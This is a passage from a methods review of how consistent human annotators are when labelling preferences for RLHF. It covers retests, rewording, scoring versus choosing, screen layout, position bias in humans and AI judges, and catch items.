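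κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

An annotator who chooses one of two labels 90% of the time in both rounds would repeat about 82% of their labels by chance, so repeating 85% gives a κ of only 0.17. For someone who uses the two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 85% gives a κ of 0.70.

Kappa can also be low for careful annotators. An annotator who knows which posts are offensive but presses the wrong button 5% of the time would have a κ of 0.81 if half the posts are offensive, but only 0.61 if a tenth are. It therefore helps to report raw agreement alongside kappa. In comparisons of two responses, with no ties and each response equally likely to be on the left, chance agreement is about 50%, so κ is about twice the raw agreement minus one.

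Ratings on a 100-point scale need another approach, because people rarely give exactly the same number twice. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, which in their data was roughly one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. This tolerance is stricter for annotators who use more of the scale. Two ratings picked at random from the whole scale will fall within 15 points of each other about 28% of the time. For ratings picked at random between 60 and 90, this rises to 75%, so an annotator who rates this way will seem quite consistent. To allow for such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a tolerance that depends on how much each annotator's scores usually vary. Another option is to correlate the first ratings with the second, which needs no cut-off, but the correlation will still be 1 if every rating rises by ten points.

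A tolerance can also hide changes that affect training. Suppose an annotator scores two responses at 70 and 74 one week, and at 74 and 70 the next. Each rating moved by only four points, but a developer who converts ratings into preferences would get the opposite label. For this reason, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the tolerance no higher than the difference that would change the training signal.

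Retest agreement should not be treated as an upper limit on a model's accuracy, although Abercrombie and colleagues note that researchers frequently treat agreement between annotators as one. Annotators with real preferences who slip 20% of the time repeat only 68% of their choices, but a model that always predicted the response they prefer would match 80% of their labels. If they repeat 68% because they are guessing on most pairs, no model can predict more than 68% of their labels.

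### Sixteen annotators after two weeks

Abercrombie and colleagues recruited American crowdworkers who spoke English as a first language and had perfect approval records. The workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then repeated the labelling two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

In the offence task, annotators decided whether a post was offensive. In the sentiment task, they labelled a text as positive, negative or objective. In the entailment task, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression referred to something, as "it" does in "it broke" but not in "it rained". The final column of the table gives a rough κ, assuming annotators used all the labels in a task equally often.

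| Task | Possible labels | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with another annotator | Approximate κ for own agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 |
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.49 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.59 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.54 |
| All four | | 74.2% | 66.7% | |

Annotators changed about a quarter of their labels. The offence task has the second-highest raw agreement but the lowest after correcting for chance, because random answers match more often when there are only two options. Abercrombie and others (2023) found 74.5% agreement in an earlier study of hate speech, over a similar interval and with workers from the same platform.

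The results did not match the researchers' expectation that people would be more consistent about offence and sentiment, where they would be expressing their own views, than about language. Annotators changed 27% of their answers to entailment questions, even though these are supposed to have right answers. Those changes must come from slips, difficult sentences or unclear instructions rather than from the lack of a preference. Developers should expect some changes of this kind in preference labels, even from annotators who hold firm views.

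Individual annotators' scores, averaged over the four tasks, ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%. If a few people had been guessing at everything, they would have scored much lower than the rest. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and with 200 items per person, chance alone would produce about 3 points. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from how annotators answered particular items. However, the 14 people who dropped out may have been less careful than the 16 who stayed.

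Perhaps the most important comparison is between the two agreement columns. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped it would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Annotators differed from one another on 33% of labels and from their own earlier labels on 26%. Two people with exactly the same tendencies would disagree about as often as one person does across two sessions, so roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people in this experiment could have arisen without any difference of opinion. A developer who fitted a separate model to each person's labels on these items would be fitting mostly noise.

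The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 74.2% is probably lower than it would be for ordinary items. The annotators also were not choosing between chatbot responses.

### Ten people's preferences after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of actual preference labels. The researchers wanted to know whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Each participant supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history and compared two responses to each query, one written with access to personal memories and one without. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

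When asked again, the raters preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences ("much better"), or 74%, and 17 of 29 slight ones, or 59%. The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too inconsistent and used only strong ones to test their reward model.

The 15-point difference is within sampling error. If strong and slight preferences were equally repeatable, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points in favour of slight preferences to 37 points in favour of strong ones. This range is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people. Strong preferences are probably steadier, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but this experiment is too small to measure by how much.

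The scoring is also biased against slight preferences. Participants had picked a side in all 75 comparisons the first time, but on the repeat they could answer "about the same", which the researchers counted as a failure to repeat the choice. Suppose everyone moves one step towards the middle of the scale in the second session. Every "much better" becomes "slightly better" and counts as a match, while every "slightly better" becomes "about the same" and counts as a miss. Strong preferences would score 100% and slight ones 0%, although both had weakened by the same amount. Counting reversals separately from ties would make the comparison fairer.

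Ties also lower the agreement expected by chance. Across the whole study, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were ties. Someone who chose a tie that often on the repeat, and otherwise picked a side at random, would match their original side 41% of the time instead of 50%. Correcting for chance at 41% gives 0.46 for the overall result, compared with 0.36 at 50%. The 0.46 is close to the rough figure for offensive posts in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment. The pairs were easier than usual in one respect, because the researchers had selected the 15 pairs for each participant in which personal memories made the most substantial difference.

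### Accidental repeats in PRISM

A developer who did not plan a retest may still find repeats in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on topics the participants chose. Participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number.

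Ghafouri and colleagues began with 136 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They narrowed these to 135 pairs with identical prompts, then to 65 that also had identical responses, then to 44 in which the same model had written both responses. They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

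The 57% is a share of selected inconsistencies, not of all labels. The 44 pairs exclude identical pairs scored less than 15 points apart, so they can't show how often people repeated their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. One person may also account for several of the pairs. If the researchers counted every combination, the participant who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would account for three.

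The classes depend heavily on what the conversation was about. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual ones, but none of the 18 exchanges about tastes, values or writing tasks. Much of this association is built in, because they used the type of content, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, to assign the classes. They nevertheless take the pattern as evidence that the classes are meaningful. The scores themselves hardly separate the classes, with an average gap of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences.

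Some individual classifications are also open to dispute. One participant asked whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find, and scored the same accurate answer 89 one time and 15 another. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so carelessness seems at least as likely as having no preference.

### Two copies on one screen

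PRISM's design may also explain some of the 44 pairs. In the first turn of a conversation, up to four different models respond. The conversation continues with the model the participant scored highest, and each later turn shows two responses from that model side by side. The two responses will sometimes be identical, especially in reply to a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues' filters would count them as a repeated item, even though the participant saw both at the same moment.

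Several of their examples look like this. One participant thanked a model for its helpful advice and received a reply about investing money better, which the participant scored once at 100 and once at 50. This person is very unlikely to have sent the same thanks in two separate conversations about investing and received the same reply word for word. The score of 50 also suggests that the participant saw both replies together. Kirk and colleagues found a spike at exactly 50, which they attribute to participants who did not move the slider, and someone looking at two identical replies might well score one and leave the other alone. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe include a score of exactly 50, and they class two of those four as non-attitudes. If the scores of 50 come from untouched sliders, they are measurement artifacts.

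This can't account for every case. The greeting with three different scores must have appeared on at least two screens, because no screen shows three responses from one model. But when repeats come from separate screens, the participant may have scored them beside different alternatives or at different points in a conversation. In one of the 44 pairs, a model agrees to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, and whether that reply is tactful or evasive depends on what came before it. The time between repeats is also short. The survey and conversations together took participants 70 minutes on average, so most repeats must have come within about an hour of each other.

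Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions and don't discuss shared screens. PRISM links each response to its conversation and turn, so researchers could check which pairs shared a screen.

The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues report 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 candidates (19.9%) in their main table, but 24,138 among 43,933 (54.9%) in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold and 15-point cut-off. They do not explain the difference.

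The larger count probably includes every pair with similar prompts, whether or not the responses are similar. Four responses to one opening message make six pairs with the same prompt. Since some models failed to respond, the 8,011 opening messages would produce between 42,000 and 48,000 such pairs, and the appendix reports 43,933. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 removes only 288 of the reported pairs, so nearly all of them have practically identical prompts. If this explanation is right, the 54.9% mostly reflects people giving different scores to different responses, which is what Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do. In the main table, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. That is close to the appendix's overall rate and hard to reconcile with 19.9%, so it probably comes from the larger pool too.

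The 19.9% figure has the same problem to a lesser degree. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the rest, the participant scored two texts that differed at least slightly. Neither percentage measures how often people change their rating of the same response.

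## Asking in other words or on another scale

In a retest, annotators repeat the same task later. Developers can also vary the prompt, the question they ask the annotator, or the form of the answer, and check whether the answer stays the same. A changed answer means something different in each case.

In the goldfish example, a developer could reword the prompt from "a few lines about an optimistic goldfish" to "a short verse about a goldfish who looks on the bright side", while keeping the poems, the annotator's question and the scale the same. If the annotator switches from the loose poem to the rhyming one, the phrasing may have swayed them, or they may be judging a slightly different task, since "verse" suggests rhyme.

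Alternatively, the developer could keep the same prompt and ask "Which poem do you prefer?" instead of "Which poem is better?" If the answer changes, the developer learns more about the criterion than about the poems, because someone can firmly believe that A is better made and just as firmly like B more.

Finally, the developer could keep the prompt, the poems and the criterion, but ask the annotator to score each poem out of seven instead of choosing one. If the scores and the choice favour different poems, the annotator may have misread the scale, or scoring may have drawn their attention to different features. If they give both poems a 6 and then choose B, they haven't contradicted themselves, because the scale was too coarse to show a small preference.

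Some answers would change even without rewording. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68% agreement after three days with the wording unchanged. If a rewording check on similar material found 65%, that would suggest the new wording explains very little of the disagreement.

### Writing two versions that mean the same

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend writing a second version of 10–15% of items. The two versions should make the same request but differ in word choice, sentence structure or technical vocabulary. They accept the pair "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?", as well as a request for help breaking into a computer phrased once in everyday language and once in formal terms. They reject "Is this response accurate?" paired with "Is this response accurate and complete?", because an annotator could reasonably say yes to one and no to the other.

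One of their valid pairs is doubtful. They treat "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as the same question, though they note that the two words may have different associations. A request for a cruel joke about a classmate's weight is harmful, but few people would call it dangerous. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes psychological and social harm among the possible effects of a prompt, and "dangerous" fits these less well than physical injury. An annotator who gives the joke 60 for harm and 20 for danger may be using both words correctly.

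Even logically equivalent questions can get different answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard example from survey research, in which people are asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Anyone who wouldn't allow them should want to forbid them, but the choice of verb affects the results. "Forbid" sounds harsher, so a person with mild objections might say no to both questions. That person has an opinion, but it is too weak to keep their answers consistent.

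A new question can also change people's answers by making them apply a different standard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short stretches of a vehicle's route through a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One stretch could earn more points while another showed better decisions, so people could reasonably choose either. Changing only the question, with the points system fixed, moved people's choices towards the intended standard, although the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. The researchers present this as a way to get more useful labels. It also means that a developer who sees answers change with the question shouldn't assume that annotators have no settled values. Most chatbot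 training uses single responses, for which these particular standards give the same answer, but annotators can still apply different standards when judging what is "helpful" or "harmless".

As in a retest, the direction of the changes can help explain them. If nearly everyone gives lower scores for "dangerous" than for "harmful", and mainly on prompts about insults, the words probably mean different things. If scores rise for some people and fall for others with no pattern, ordinary error or unsettled views are more likely.

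Testing equivalence before collecting any labels is safer. A developer could show the pairs to several people who won't be annotating and ask whether anyone could sensibly answer the two versions differently. Including some pairs that differ in substance would show whether the reviewers are paying attention. Software that measures sentence similarity can find candidate pairs but can't replace this step, since changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" alters a sentence's meaning but barely alters its wording. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 1,000 pairs might take two to four hours of skilled work. That is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is hardly enough time to write a second version and not enough to check it as well.

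### Both versions to one person, or one version each

Ghafouri and colleagues describe two ways to use the pairs. In a split design, different annotators see different versions, and the developer compares the two sets of answers. This requires no extra labels, and annotators can't notice the repetition. In a within-person design, each annotator judges both versions, preferably in sessions days apart.

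The within-person design usually measures an average shift more precisely. Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, and people's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.7. If one group of 50 people rates each version, the developer can estimate the average effect of the wording to within about 12 points. If the same 50 people rate both versions, the margin falls to about 6 points with the same number of ratings, because differences between lenient and strict annotators cancel out.

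A split design can miss changes that go in both directions. If half the annotators rate the second version 40 points higher and the other half rate it 40 points lower, the averages will be the same, and the overall spread of ratings may be too. Only the within-person design can show that everyone changed their answer and help a developer decide which annotators' labels to trust.

Asking the question again in other words has the same problems as a retest. Annotators may repeat an answer they remember, which hides the effect of the wording, or change their answer because of tiredness or practice, which can be mistaken for that effect. Half the annotators should therefore see the versions in the opposite order.

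Neither design separates the effect of the wording from ordinary error. To do that, the developer needs some annotators to see version A twice or version B twice, with the same interval between ratings as for those who see one of each. Suppose the differences between two ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points when the wording stays the same and 25 points when it changes. If error and wording act independently, their variances add, so the wording contributes a standard deviation of √(25² − 20²) = 15 points. Ordinary error makes up 400/625, or 64%, of the variance that a simple rewording check would have found. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats labelling as a form of measurement, also recommends collecting repeated judgments and using crossed designs, and predicts that the additional cost will be modest.

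### Seven pairs of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the effects of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset not designed for this purpose. For that dataset, Li and colleagues had asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, with an example at each end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and expected one prompt in each of the other four to get a higher harm rating.

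Every participant rated every prompt, so seven pairs should give 700 comparisons, but Ghafouri and colleagues report 673. The table shows the 281 comparisons from the three pairs they considered equivalent.

| Pair | Comparisons | Average ratings | Differed by 15 points or less | Differed by 16–30 | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
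| Security research | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| All three | 281 | | 70.8% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The missing comparisons matter little here. Depending on how those annotators answered, the 16.7% would have been between 15.7% and 22%.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret differences of more than 30 points as constructed preferences, reasoning that annotators were reacting to the wording and not to the request. This interpretation holds only if the prompts in each pair are equivalent, and one researcher judged that alone. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and say independent checks would strengthen the result.

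The Goldman Sachs pair shows how loosely they used the term. One prompt is about the degrees that senior executives at the bank most commonly hold. The other is about where its current chief executive went to college and what they studied. The prompts are about different facts, and match only in that both facts are public and neither could do much harm. The pair is reasonable for checking whether people rate harmless requests alike, but it doesn't test the effect of wording. The 5.0% may also be low because, with averages of 6.2, most ratings must have been near the bottom of the scale, where there is little room to differ by 30 points.

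The way Li and colleagues built PluriHarms is another reason for doubt. They had a language model write 11 variants of each of several thousand starting prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and kept at most two variants of each. Two similar prompts in the dataset may therefore be variants of the same starting prompt, written to differ in harm. The intended harm levels had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings. Li and colleagues used these levels in their own analysis, so it should be possible to check whether the prompts in each "equivalent" pair had the same intended level.

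On the security research pair, more than a fifth of annotators gave two ratings more than 30 points apart, but the two averages are almost the same. The changes must have gone in both directions and cancelled out, so a split design would have found no average effect. The wording may have affected people in opposite ways, or the annotators may just have been imprecise. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

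Ordinary error could produce large differences between ratings even if wording had no effect. If each rating contained an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, 16.7% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points. This simple model predicts that only 51% of pairs would be within 15 points of each other, but 71% were. Errors that were small for most people and large for a few, or small for obvious cases and large for difficult ones, could produce both the 16.7% and the 71%.

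The nuclear reactor pair is better evidence that the difference between the prompts mattered. Its averages differ by 15 points, and random errors by 91 people would almost never produce a gap that large. But the cause is unclear. The two requests use different technical terms, so some annotators may not have recognised the danger in one of them, while others may have thought one was more reckless. One annotator gave the prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as their most striking case of a constructed preference, but the annotator may instead have misunderstood one of the prompts.

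### Pairs that should get different ratings

For the four pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues did not consider equivalent, they checked whether annotators gave the higher rating to the prompt that seemed more harmful. For example, they expected a prompt about how a school records and shares grades to get a lower rating than one about the personal details it keeps on its pupils, and it did, with an average of 28.4 compared with 51.1.

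Ghafouri and colleagues report that 27.0% of the 392 answers to these four pairs were consistent, 65.1% marginal and 7.9% strongly inconsistent, but they define "consistent" in two conflicting ways. In the main text, an answer is consistent if the more harmful prompt scores up to 15 points higher, and marginal if it scores 16 to 30 points higher. In the appendix, an answer is consistent only if the more harmful prompt scores more than 15 points higher, and marginal if the two scores are within 15 points of each other. If someone rates the prompt about personal details 20 points higher, their answer is therefore marginal under the main text's definition but consistent under the appendix's.

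The reported figures fit only the definition in the appendix. On one pair, 79.8% of annotators were marginal and 3.0% were strongly inconsistent, while the average ratings differed by 6.3 points. Under the definition in the main text, each marginal annotator would have rated the more harmful prompt at least 16 points higher. The averages would then differ by at least 9.8 points, even if every strongly inconsistent annotator had rated the less harmful prompt 100 points higher.

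Under the appendix's definition, a large marginal group is no cause for concern, because an annotator who considers both prompts extremely harmful and reasonably rates each 95 counts as marginal. The strongly inconsistent answers are more informative. Under both definitions, these are answers in which the annotator rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these 31 answers as probable non-attitudes, but without a retest in the same wording, some could equally be slips.

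### A survey of 15 people

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts from PluriHarms and 15 items in the style of PRISM, all from 1 to 100. The average ratings of the two versions in a PluriHarms pair differed by a mean of 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) differed by 15 points or more on at least one pair.

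One of Ghafouri and colleagues' figures is probably wrong, or they calculated it differently from how they describe it. They give a standard deviation of 11.5 points for the two shifts, so the shifts must have been about 26 and 10 points. But if 13 of the 15 people moved by less than 15 points, the average could reach only about 25, even if the other two moved by 99.

The survey also mixes two kinds of rewording. In the published PRISM example, the prompt and response stay the same and only the question changes, from how much the participant likes the answer to how much they "prefer" it. Preferring something usually means liking it more than something else, but the participants had only one response to judge. Like the PluriHarms analysis, the survey had no group that saw the same wording twice.

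### Scoring and choosing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can reverse their preferences when the form of the answer changes. They used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Most reversals were in this direction, whereas random slips would produce reversals in both directions about equally often if the two bets were equally attractive. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about the chance of winning.

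The same thing could happen in RLHF, where developers often treat scores and choices as interchangeable. If response A scores 6 and response B scores 5, they can record a preference for A without asking anyone to compare the two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this conversion on 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. Some annotators scored each response from 1 to 7, while others chose the better response in each pair or declared a tie. The researchers combined three people's answers for each format and concluded that the resulting preferences differed about 60% of the time.

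Most of this disagreement involves ties:

| Result for the same pair of responses | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and choices favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One gave a tie and the other a preference | 45.0% |
| Scores and choices favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

Scores produced ties in 40.8% of pairs. People gave most responses more than 4 out of 7, so two good responses could easily get the same score even if one was slightly better. A developer who converts scores into preferences would lose these small differences but wouldn't learn anything false. The 14.2% of pairs on which the two formats gave opposite preferences are a bigger concern, because the format would determine which label the developer trains on. They make up about a third of the pairs on which both formats gave a preference.

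But this experiment doesn't show how often a person would reverse their own preference. Thirteen people did the scoring and a different 13 did the choosing, so the differences between formats include differences between people. Bansal and colleagues found that even when the format stayed the same, one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. A third group using one of the two formats would have shown how much disagreement to expect without a change of format.

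Bansal and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, score responses and choose between them, which removes differences between people as a cause of disagreement. Over 42,000 comparisons, its scores and choices disagreed 58% of the time and favoured opposite responses 8.9% of the time. Again, most disagreements involved a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo is very old, so its reversal rate is a poor guide to current AI judges, let alone people.

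In another test, annotators scored each response while looking at both. Bansal and colleagues converted these scores into preferences and compared them with the preferences from responses scored one at a time. The two sets of preferences disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as scores and choices did, so the disagreement can't come only from replacing numbers with a choice. Seeing the responses together may change what people notice, although ordinary error could again explain much of the disagreement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, found that direct comparison can exaggerate minor differences in tone or style. It also notes that scoring responses separately can make subtle differences hard to detect, so neither format is obviously closer to a person's real preference.

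The feedback format also affected which trained model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, then had people judge the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected responses, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

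Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but their evidence is stronger for choices than for scores. The 0.7-point difference under scoring is well within sampling error for 553 instructions, so it doesn't show that scoring favours the model trained on scores. The results do suggest that a developer who trains and evaluates only with choices could see a large improvement that mostly disappears when people score the responses instead.

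### The layout of the screen

Developers also decide how to arrange questions on the annotator's screen. Kern and colleagues compared five layouts by randomly assigning 917 American crowdworkers to them. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language using the same definitions, and three people in each group labelled each tweet.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
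|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators could tick both labels, but some may have stopped after one. Seeing the labels together may also have encouraged people to distinguish between them more sharply. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

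This split design with random assignment gives convincing evidence of how the layouts changed the averages, but it can't show which individuals would have changed their answers. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the same labels and found that the variance in the overall shares across the five layouts was 13 to 15 times what they would expect from the sampling of tweets alone. Collecting more labels with one layout wouldn't reveal these differences.

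The differences carried over into trained models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on each set of labels and tested each resulting model on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2–80.2% for the others. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets.) Its predictions also differed more from the other four models' predictions than those four differed from one another. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen model in the middle. No layout was clearly best, and the study had no independent set of correct answers to judge them by.

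Reiter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with seven language models as annotators and included the same-design control that the PluriHarms analysis lacks. They varied whether the models judged both labels together, whether they saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether they had to state their confidence, but kept the instructions and definitions the same. The median chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 when a model repeated the task with the same design and 0.76 when the design changed. For the comparison between designs, they used each model's most common answer from three runs, which removes some of the random variation, so that variation alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

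A layout that asked about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by nearly 3. A developer who uses both human annotators and AI judges therefore has to test the layout on each.

Until researchers know which layout is best, Kern and colleagues suggest using several in the same dataset, so that a model can't learn the quirks of just one. This would also be useful for preference labels if the developer assigns layouts at random and records which one each annotator saw. Otherwise, two annotators who saw different screens could appear to have different values.

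## Changing the order, the alternatives and the setting

A developer can catch annotators who favour one side of the screen by swapping the two responses and checking whether they still choose the same response. Other parts of the setting can also change while the item nominally stays the same, such as which other responses are shown and what annotators believe about the model.

### Reading the results of a swap

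A pair shown in both orders has four possible outcomes. The table gives the answers of two imaginary annotators to 100 pairs.

| Choice with A on the left | Choice with B on the left | What stayed the same | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Response A | 34 | 34 |
| B | B | Response B | 34 | 34 |
| A | B | Left side | 16 | 30 |
| B | A | Right side | 16 | 2 |

Ghafouri and colleagues define order consistency as the share of pairs on which an annotator picks the same response in both orders. Both annotators score 68%, because each switched responses on 32 of 100 pairs, but their switches follow different patterns. The first annotator picked the left side in both orders on 16 of those pairs and the right side on the other 16, as expected from random slips. The second picked the left side in both orders on 30 pairs and the right side on only two. Random switches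 would split 23 to 9 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the second annotator almost certainly leans left.

Unlike a rewording check, an order check can detect a lean toward one side without a comparison group that sees the same version twice. If the developer randomly decides which response starts on the left, ordinary error should lead labelers to choose the left side both times about as often as the right side both times. A clear imbalance between the two therefore suggests a lean.

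A developer can estimate the lean without repeating any pairs. The second annotator clicks left in 64% of all showings and right in 36%, and this 28-point gap equals the difference between the 30 and the 2 in the table. If positions are random, ordinary labels show the same gap. The developer should calculate it separately for each annotator, since opposite leans cancel out in the total. Counting random switches still requires repeats.

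The Bradley-Terry model can include a lean as an extra term, b:

P(left response chosen) = σ(r(left) − r(right) + b).

If b is 0.4, one of two equally good responses is chosen 60% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. A response that leads by three points is chosen 97% of the time on the left and 93% on the right. Position therefore matters most for close pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret low order consistency as a sign of "satisficing", which means settling for an acceptable answer to get through the task. That fits an annotator who favors the left response on every kind of pair, but one who switches only on close pairs may have preferences so weak that position can change the choice.

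Randomizing which response appears on the left stops a reward model from learning that the left-hand response is better, but the individual labels still contain whatever noise the raters' bias toward one side added.

### Position effects in people and in AI judges

Position can have a large effect on choices between identical options. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

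Researchers have found much smaller effects when people compare AI responses. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and AI judges on multilingual data, repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped. On average, more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same, so position and ordinary error together changed fewer than one in ten. However, annotators could declare a tie, and memory may have raised the figure if the same person saw both versions close together.

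*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference between the two response positions in its dataset of human preferences. It suggests, as one of several possible explanations, that the response people read later may make a stronger impression. If the figure is a gap in percentage points and ties don't affect it, annotators chose one position about 52.5% of the time and the other about 47.5%.

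We can infer little about individuals from either result. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a design that scores each person, using 15 pairs and the same 15 in reverse. Fifteen pairs are enough to identify someone who always clicks on one side. But if position determines 20% of a person's choices, the estimate from 15 pairs has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

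AI judges often favor one position more strongly than people do, though not always the same position. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) swapped the order of the responses and found that Google's PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs. In 94% of those cases, it picked the first position. The smallest version of the model picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from coin flips. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response over 60% of the time.

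The same study reports that humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. This may not show whether position affected their choices. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people chose, to test the models fairly, the choices would split evenly between the positions even if people had favored one of them.

### Items with a known answer

A catch item has an answer that any attentive annotator should give. Developers can make one by showing two identical responses or by pairing a sensible response with an obvious failure.

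Qiu and colleagues asked eight annotators to rate how similar pairs of responses were, and included some pairs of identical texts. The annotators gave these the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgments and one point less in the other two, so they were evidently reading the responses and using the scale the right way round. In a preference task, the right answer for identical responses is a tie. If the interface doesn't allow ties, no single choice is right or wrong, but a series of them would show whether an annotator favours one side.

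Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, screened participants using obvious driving failures. Participants compared videos of a simulated car, and in two of the pairs one car hit a guardrail or ran a red light while the other drove normally. Participants stayed in the analysis only if they strongly preferred the normal driving and said they were extremely confident. After this and other quality checks, 146 of 259 participants remained. The confidence requirement may have removed some attentive people who are reluctant to call themselves extremely confident.

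Some datasets contain catch items by accident. In PRISM, a model sometimes repeated the participant's message word for word. One participant scored such a reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the participant hadn't read the reply before giving it a 47. Another participant gave a repeated message a 91, but that message was a statement that someone was clearly confused, so the participant may have taken the repetition for agreement. Developers should therefore test their catch items on a few careful readers first.

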